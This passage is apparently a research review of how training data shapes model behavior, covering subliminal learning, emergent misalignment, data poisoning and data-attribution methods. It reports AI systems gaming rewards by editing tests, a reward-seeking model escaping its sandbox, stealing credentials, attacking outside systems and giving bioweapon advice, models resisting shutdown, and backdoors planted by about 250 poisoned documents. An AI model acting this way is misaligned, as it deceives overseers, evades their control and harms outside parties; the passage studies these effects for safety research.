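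1. They fine-tuned a model to prefer a particular animal, such as the elephant. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher write sequences of numbers and filtered the results.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. This was the student.
4. They measured how likely the student was to name the elephant as a favorite animal, and compared it with a control student trained on numbers from the original model.

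The student became more likely than the control to name the elephant, although its fine-tuning data was only numbers. The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on those sequences named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings.

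A datasheet could accurately describe that file as a million sequences of numbers, with no personal data or offensive content, and nobody reading it would think of cats. Reading the file itself wouldn't help much either. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used training examples that people and language models had screened for any connection to Ronald Reagan. Training on them still raised the share of answers in which the model named Reagan as its favorite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

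Tang's team looked for the signal by replacing each number with a random one, while keeping each number about as frequent as it was in the teacher's output. In Pythia models, this scrambled data still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, which means the frequencies alone carried much of the preference. In OLMo models, it produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger assistants found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters more in those models.

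Other traits can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student trained on numbers to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favorite animal more often.

### Why the starting model matters

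Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same parameters. A simplified version with one small training step shows why.

Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs, on whatever text the student will train on, responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

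d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. That same change, d, made the teacher prefer elephants, so a student that moves along it will tend to acquire the same preference.

The argument requires a shared starting point, small changes and a student that imitates the teacher's outputs directly. If the two models start with different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the approximation fails. In practice, student models also take many training steps and usually learn from sampled text, so the theorem explains why traits can transfer but doesn't predict how strongly.

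Tang and colleagues have shown that transfer doesn't require a shared starting model. Cloud's earlier tests had suggested that it might, because they mostly found no transfer between different starting models. The table gives some of Tang's results for number sequences. The gains are percentage points of probability for the teacher's animal, relative to a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
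|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases often followed such long training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer was also weak in the Qwen experiment, where a Llama model trained on the same million sequences named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

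The gap between teachers that share the student's starting model and those that don't is less reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang's team found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built from the student's own starting model. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number sequences, because the probabilities include those for animal names. Removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

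### Narrow data with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, data that is easy to understand has an unexpected effect on the model. In the original experiment, Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it became broadly malicious. The same answers had little such effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for teaching.

The insecure answers were identical, so the difference had to come from the requests. Betley's team suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, but secretly adding flaws to someone's program implies bad intentions. By this explanation, the model learns what sort of character would give such an answer.

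*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that the teaching dataset can cause misalignment that ordinary questions rarely reveal. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset again showed almost no misbehavior on ordinary questions. But 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions came with wording similar to the training requests, such as a note that the task was "for legitimate purposes only". One model, asked for its views on gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

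Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings. Someone who read that the data was 80% helpful conversation would expect a safe model, and standard tests would seem to confirm it.

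The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and an auditor would be more likely to miss subtle errors.

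Some training examples have odd effects even though nothing is wrong with any of them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley's team trained a model to give 19th-century bird names and found that it behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment by Betley's team, which mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The 90 answers had a distinctive format. When Dubiński's team asked models trained this way for their name in that format, 31% of the answers were "Hitler", but the models behaved normally when the format wasn't used.

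A developer could check all 90 answers one at a time and find nothing to remove. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) similarly concludes that post-training answers appropriate in their original context can still produce unsafe behavior elsewhere, so filtering individual examples may not be enough.

### Cheating on rewarded tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task, such as editing the automatic tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways.

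*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. The broader misbehavior disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and being bad, and it fell substantially when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Neither fix required different coding tasks, so a list of the tasks would have been the same for the models that misbehaved more broadly and those that didn't.

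Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments, all of which they knew the model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

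The model looked well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader, and the researchers say its misalignment was very hard to detect with normal evaluations. "Reinforcement learning on coding tasks" would be an accurate description of the training whether or not the environments could be cheated. To anticipate the problem, an outsider would have needed to know that they could be, how often the model cheated, and whether the developer had caught it.

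Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Knowing that a model had cheated in training would therefore justify more testing, but would not show which other misbehavior to expect.

### Material too small to appear in a summary

In 2025 Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

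At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about one token in 68 million of a corpus the size of Apertus's, which is far larger than the corpora in the experiment. No table of sources and percentages could show so small a share. The developer might not know about the documents either, since an attacker could put them on the public web and wait for a crawler to collect them.

Small amounts can also matter when nobody intends harm. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a very small amount of cheating in the example answers used to train models was enough to make them cheat later in reinforcement learning, even if they otherwise didn't. In Dubiński's experiments, 5% insecure code still caused misalignment when the prompt resembled the training data. A developer that reported only the main categories of its fine-tuning data could easily omit either kind of example without meaning to mislead.

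### What the corpus says about AI

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. People who write documentation ordinarily have no reason to treat this text as a separate category. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether they should by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

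The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which included most discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines and other nonhuman characters. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, only about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

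| Training data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and it carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. The effect remained after all four models had received the same post-training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

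The effect of the bad examples was less predictable. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, reversing the effect seen before post-training. This resembles the experiment in which 4chan posts made a pretrained model more toxic but the finished one less so. If a developer discloses that a large share of its training text is about dangerous AI, outsiders therefore get only weak evidence about its assistant. They would get somewhat better evidence from a disclosure that it had added many good examples.

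Tice's team tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent. The team could afford only one training run per model and left out reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training at leading companies. Still, the difference between 9% and 34% is too large to ignore, and nothing on the EU form would reveal it, because the Commission doesn't ask how much of a corpus is about AI or how the AI in it behaves.

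### When the model reads it

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) showed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the timing of training data can matter as well as its content. They wrote a constitution (a set of principles for an assistant) and had another model add short first-person reflections based on it to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

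Two models with 3 billion parameters were trained on the same reflections, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. Both then received identical post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the first model was 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices such as deception. With smaller models and less data, the gap was only about 4 points. A table of data composition would be almost the same for both models at either scale.

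Minder's team also removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the post-training data. The model that had seen reflections from the start still cited the missing articles, on average about a fifth as often as it did with the full data. An ordinary model never cited them. Islam and Zaman point to this work as a reason a description of later training can't replace an account of pretraining.

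Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used ordinary example answers instead of answers to the same prompts that expressed the same character as the reflections. A forecaster would therefore need to know both what the model read in pretraining and whether post-training matched it.

Researchers disagree on how much timing matters. Tice's team added good examples during only the last 1% of base-model training, and the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. Minder's team found that reflections added late in training made a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, but weren't enough to change its choices in the dilemmas. The two teams used different texts and tests, so both results could be right.

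### How well the effects hold up

Many of these effects may be weaker in commercial models. Most of Tang's detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters and a harmless preference for an animal. The emergent misalignment studies fine-tuned a model on a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas a real developer would mix any such examples with a lot of ordinary data. In OpenAI's tests, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. After 10,000 such examples, Dubiński's team could still elicit misalignment with a coding prompt, but in only 0.41% of answers.

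Emergent misalignment also depends on details that seem trivial. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the prompts but not their content shrank the effect by 52.5% on average. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure code made a model more misaligned when applied at some points in pretraining and slightly safer at others.

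These results give good reason to doubt that a small amount of bad data will ruin a model. But they imply that a description of the data is less useful, since a forecaster would also need to know the format and the exact state of the model before fine-tuning.

Model size is less reassuring. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, while those with fewer than 70 billion did not. Anthropic's cheating model was also large. Results from small models could therefore understate the problem for some dispositions and overstate it for others.

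The best evidence that these effects follow a pattern comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how far the behavior spread to others. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

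Here p is the rate of the behavior on the subject in the training data, and q is the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. α and β are constants for that pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would then give unsafe home-repair advice 50% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, it would give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time.

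Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. The line also worked for models the researchers left out when fitting it, though much better for flattery than for unsafe advice. But they had to measure p in the trained model, so the formula helps someone with access to the model much more than someone with only a description of its data. For unsafe advice, the slope also depended on which layers the developer trained, which a data summary would not include. Updating only the last three layers made the behavior spread less than updating the first three.

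### Naming the model that wrote the data

Subliminal learning is another reason for outsiders to want the name of the model that generated a developer's synthetic data, which is already an item on the EU form. By testing that model, they could discover traits that they would not find by reading the data.

The teacher's name would be more useful if the developer also said whether the teacher and student started from the same parameters. In Tang's experiments with numbers, a teacher built from the same model as the student typically had a much larger effect than an unrelated one. Outsiders can look up the ancestry of many open-weight models, but they don't know whether GPT-6 Astra started from the same parameters as GPT-5.6, which wrote some of its training data. They would also need to know whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities, because unrelated teachers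 were often just as effective when the student learned from probabilities.

Testing a teacher model won't reveal everything it might pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears, either at the beginning or at the end. Both kinds of teacher showed about the same preference for bears, but those trained with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of it. An outsider who tested both would have expected similar students. To predict the difference, the outsider would also need to know how each teacher was trained, and might then need to know the same about the model that wrote the teacher's data.

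## Forecasting behavior by analyzing the data itself

Someone with a dataset can run its examples through a model and measure how the model responds. This can reveal patterns that would not appear in any description of the data, such as a hidden preference for cats in lists of numbers. Most of these methods are recent, and so far they are better at detecting that a dataset will change a model than at predicting how much.

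### Reading the examples

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's behavior people can predict just by reading its training data. They built 6,575 small datasets, typically with about 150 questions and answers each. Each dataset was meant to resemble ordinary training material but cause one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

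The team then asked machine-learning researchers which of the eight behaviors each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance is that high because many datasets caused several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but this overstates its skill. About 67% of the datasets made a model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol often defaulted to it. A stricter score counts only the behavior each dataset was built to cause. On that score, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

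People would probably do better on ordinary data, since the team had searched for effects that were hard to foresee. The study also gives a reason to think better forecasting methods could work, because the effects depended largely on the data. The team built the datasets using one small model, but 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

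### Adding the data's average to the model

The method in *From Data to Behavior* uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer (stage of calculation) while it processes text. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the effects of data like their Reagan examples:

1. They ran training examples through the starting model and recorded its activations at the last token of each, at every layer.
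2. They averaged these over the dataset, which gave one list of numbers per layer.
3. They asked the same model test questions, such as who its favorite leader was. While it answered, they added each layer's average, multiplied by a scaling factor, to its activations.
4. They counted how often the answers named Reagan, and used that share as the forecast.

For each layer, the change in step 3 is:

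a′ = a + α × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) ÷ n

- a is the model's activations as it answers, and a′ is the altered version.
- h₁ to hₙ are the activations recorded for the n training examples.
- α is the scaling factor.

This is meant to imitate the effect of training without changing any parameters. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

| Favorite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
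|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change for three of the four, and came close to predicting its size for two. It forecast a modest increase for Reagan, but the model named him almost every time. It forecast a rise for New York City, but the rate collapsed.

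A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o both scored zero on all four datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained that data can carry hidden traits and listed themes to look for. But the researchers had already screened the data with keywords and AI judges, so similar checks were unlikely to find much.

The way the researchers chose the scaling factor makes the method look better than it is. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported what they call the best result. If "best" means closest to the truth, a forecaster couldn't choose the factor this way before the model was trained. Elsewhere they describe choosing the value that brings out the trait most strongly while the model still writes coherently. That rule could be applied in advance, but it favors forecasts of a rise, which may be why the method missed the fall for New York City. With 32 Reagan examples, raising the factor from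 2 to 3 changed the forecast from 21.4% to 3.2%. The researchers also counted small predicted shifts as no prediction, using a threshold that varied by model and task, so the published results may leave out some false alarms.

In the New York City experiment, fine-tuning a control on ordinary data cut the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have slightly raised the preference compared with ordinary training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences that start high fluctuate more even when the data is neutral, and recommends comparing each result with a neutral training run. But the fluctuations it measured look far too small to explain a fall of 72 points.

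Wang's team also forecast how often the model would comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions that didn't mention safety, the rate rose from 40.8% to 44.9%, below the forecast of 52.1%. For instructions that did mention safety, adding twice the data's average gave a forecast of 47.3%, and subtracting the same amount gave 48.0%. Because opposite changes gave similar forecasts, some of the forecast rise probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data. Disturbance can't fully explain the rise, because adding random numbers lowered the rate.

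The panda forecast took about 7 minutes on one GPU, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning. But anyone able to make the forecast could also have trained the model and tested it directly. The difference would matter more for a developer comparing hundreds of datasets or using a much larger model. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source, and the researchers left testing mixtures with ordinary data for later work.

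### Scoring examples for a chosen trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let researchers search data for one trait at a time. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain-language description of the trait is enough to automate this. Researchers then use the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behavior most.

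In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the formula for scoring a training example:

score = v · (a_training − a_own)

In this formula, v is the persona vector, a_training is the model's activations on the answer in the training data, and a_own is its activations on the answer it would have given on its own. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. Suppose a training answer measures 5 along the flattery direction. If the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 4. If it measures 4.5, the score is only 0.5, because the model already flatters and training on the example would change it little.

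Kowal and colleagues tested several scoring methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model substantially less malicious, while training on only those examples made it more malicious. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset scored about 1 out of 100 for malice, but training on a selected part of that dataset raised the score roughly tenfold. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide a small group of examples with a large effect.

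Persona-vector scores worked well when the harmful examples were closely related to the trait, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable for wrong answers to math problems, though training on these can also make a model malicious. This is a serious weakness because a person reading the data is also least likely to see the danger in such examples.

A simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, did well on real data. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, raised a model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that this version rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

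### Tracing behavior to individual examples

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if its developer removed one training example and retrained it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training example, and q is a test text.
- ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are lists of how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on each text.
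- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change.

In an invented model with one parameter, if ∇L(q) is 2, ∇L(z) is 3 and H is 6, the influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. The effect of removing z is the influence divided by the number of training examples, so with a million examples, the loss on q would rise by about one millionth.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point of lowest loss, but developers usually stop earlier. H is also far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. To test whether the results can still be trusted, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the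 fact or pattern itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed datamodels in 2022 to predict how a model would behave if its training data were different, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset, then fit a formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. In the simplest version, each example has a score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores for the examples included. Training that many models is practical when they are small, but hardly so for frontier models.

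*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual test of data attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score. It is the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts and those of models retrained on random subsets of the data, so 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are uncorrelated. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), a newer kind of influence function scored at most 0.11 on a language model with 14 million parameters, even after the researchers had tried many settings. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting text, both very common in web corpora, makes these methods less accurate.

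A high correlation between measurements made before fine-tuning and later changes can show which test questions will be affected without showing which dataset will affect them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such a correlation, of about 0.8 across test questions, and points out this limitation.

### Finding effects nobody thought to look for

All of these methods require someone to choose a behavior to test. Two others can suggest one.

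In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the instruction that would make a model most likely to write a given dataset. If a model wrote the data while following a hidden instruction, no other instruction should fit the data better on average. Their method, SALVE, first finds a string of numbers that works like an instruction, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best fit the data. Given number sequences from a model told to love a certain animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4 mini, which proposed instructions after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, never named the animal.

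SALVE also worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, as long as the data still changed the model trained on it. It was much less reliable when they had created the preference by altering the first model's activations. It identified the animal even in data that barely changed the Llama models trained on it until the researchers modified the training method. Finding a trait in the data therefore doesn't establish that a model will acquire it.

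*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging result for forecasting. The researchers studied Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3, part of which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in the better answers than in the worse ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and compared these differences with how its answers had changed.

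The differences explained about 90% of the variation in the changes across the whole dataset, and 58% when the researchers made separate predictions for different kinds of prompt. The differences also showed that many preferred answers complied with unsafe requests and, as this suggested, the model became worse at refusing such requests. The 90% figure is high partly because the researchers took the test prompts from Dolci and measured the changes using the same features. But the safety result also held on a separate refusal test.

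### Who could run these analyses

| Method | Data needed | Model needed | Behavior chosen in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data2Behavior | A sample of examples | Starting model | Yes |
| Persona vectors | Each example to be scored | Starting model | Yes |
| Influence functions | Each example to be scored | Usually the trained model | Yes |
| Datamodels | The full dataset | Many models trained on parts of it | Yes |
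| SALVE | The dataset | Starting model | No |
| Comparing preferred and rejected answers | Both sets of answers | A model whose activations can be read | No |

All of these methods require the data itself, so even a long description of it isn't enough. Most also require the model's activations or parameters, which outsiders can't see if the model is closed. A developer that wants to keep its data and model secret could let a trusted auditor run the analysis on the developer's computers and publish the results.

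Developers could also publish statistics about their training data themselves. For example, a developer could disclose that preferred answers comply with unsafe requests more often than rejected ones, which would help a buyer without revealing the answers. Publishing the average flattery score of a fine-tuning dataset would also reveal little about its sources. But such figures depend on the test questions, the layer and the scaling factor, so someone other than the developer should set these before anyone sees the results. An auditor would also have to confirm that the developer had analyzed the data it trained on, and a neutral dataset should be scored the same way for comparison.

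These experiments cover little of what goes into a leading model. Apart from the influence-function tests on small models, they mostly used fine-tuning or preference data, not a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning is even harder to analyze beforehand because there is no finished dataset, so an auditor would need the tasks and the scoring rule instead. Hu and colleagues cite early work by Biddulph and Carroll that searches for instructions in a similar way to find out how a model could cheat on such tasks.

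## What models with fully published training data have shown

Few developers would let an outsider run such analyses on their training data, but some have published all of it. Their models show the most that disclosure could achieve, because a summary can save readers a lot of computing but can't contain more information about a corpus than the corpus itself. If people can't predict a behavior from the full data, they can't predict it from a summary either.

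### The main open-data models

Researchers rely mostly on five model families. The comparisons of their strength below come from *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and from Ettinger and colleagues' announcement of OLMo 3. Ai2 makes the OLMo models, so it isn't a neutral judge.

| Family | What outsiders can get | How strong the models are |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | The corpus, the order in which the models read it, and many checkpoints, but no post-training | The largest scores near chance on MMLU |
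| OLMo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | Data, code and checkpoints for every stage, including post-training | The 32-billion-parameter version came close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size |
| Olmicro (2026), the newest OLMo release | Data, code, logs and 1,707 checkpoints for five base models | The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | The data mix, checkpoints and post-training data | Averages 56.7 on the same tests with 3 billion parameters |
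| Marin (2025) | Data, code and detailed retrospectives of the training runs | Behind OLMo 3 in Ai2's 2025 tests |
| Apertus (2025, updated 2026) | Data, code and, for version 1.5, a checkpoint from each stage of post-training | The original was behind OLMo 3 in the same tests |

All of them are far weaker than frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Even open-data developers leave gaps in their descriptions. In Islam and Zaman's audit, Pythia and OLMo 3 each scored 17 out of 24, Marin scored 16, and the original Apertus scored 15. No model outside the open-data group scored above 10.

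### Finding one sentence in trillions of tokens

Nobody can read a corpus of this size, so researchers have built software to search it. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues introduced WIMBD (*What's In My Big Data?*), which counts duplicates, web domains or phrases in a corpus by splitting the work among many processors and adding up the results. They used it to show that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, which a list of sources would not reveal.

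Infini-gram finds any string of words, however long. It treats every position in the corpus as the start of a passage that runs to the end, and sorts all these passages in advance. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All passages that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list. To count "the", the software finds the first and last passages that begin with it, which are entries 5 and 6, so the count is two. It finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search, which takes about 42 steps for a list of 4.6 trillion entries.

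Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built on infini-gram to link a model's answer to matching passages in its training data. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,". OLMoTrace processes such an answer as follows:

1. Starting from each token, it finds the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. From "The", it matches the whole clause. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, such as the one starting at "space".
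2. It keeps the runs that would be least likely to occur by chance, which it estimates by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' tests, it keeps 23 runs.
3. It fetches up to 10 training documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer.

This takes about 4.5 seconds. The user can then open a document about the Space Needle and usually find the web page it came from.

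Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer. The model may have learned the date from thousands of pages that worded it differently. If so, deleting the matching documents and retraining would not change the answer. A source can also influence a model without producing a match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), when researchers renamed the variables in copied code, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival tool at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as Kandpal's team did when they deleted documents that supported trivia answers.

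### What researchers have found in open data

Anyone can search an open corpus for test questions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that SmolLM3's post-training data includes exercises based on the rules of IFEval, a test of following instructions, and synthetic questions derived from the training set of GSM8K, a mathematics test. This practice is common and legitimate, but it makes high scores on those two tests weaker evidence of general ability. A buyer who knew only that the model had trained on "instruction data" would have no reason to discount those scores.

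A match with test material needs interpretation too. When an OLMo model solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found a line of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data. The line just calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, so the match is poor evidence that the model had seen the problem.

Open data also lets outsiders study which kinds of writing support an ability. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Matlin and Chakraborty, who sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's corpus and estimated each one's influence on four tests. Literature, customer-support exchanges and other text rich in dialogue had an unusually large influence on the model's answers to questions about people's feelings and intentions. The researchers then used unlearning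 to remove the effect of the most influential literary documents from the model. Its score on those questions fell further than when they removed random literary documents, which is much better evidence of cause than a textual match.

Some findings concern behavior nobody would have thought to test. Bhalla and colleagues found that OLMo 3's preference data contained a cluster of requests for stories in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas in it. Ai2 reports that preference training made the model more willing to write such stories.

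But full data can also fail to explain a change that researchers already know about. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of products. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open models, preference training raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet among 260,000 pairs of answers in OLMo 3's preference data, Parikh found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that recommended one of these brands.

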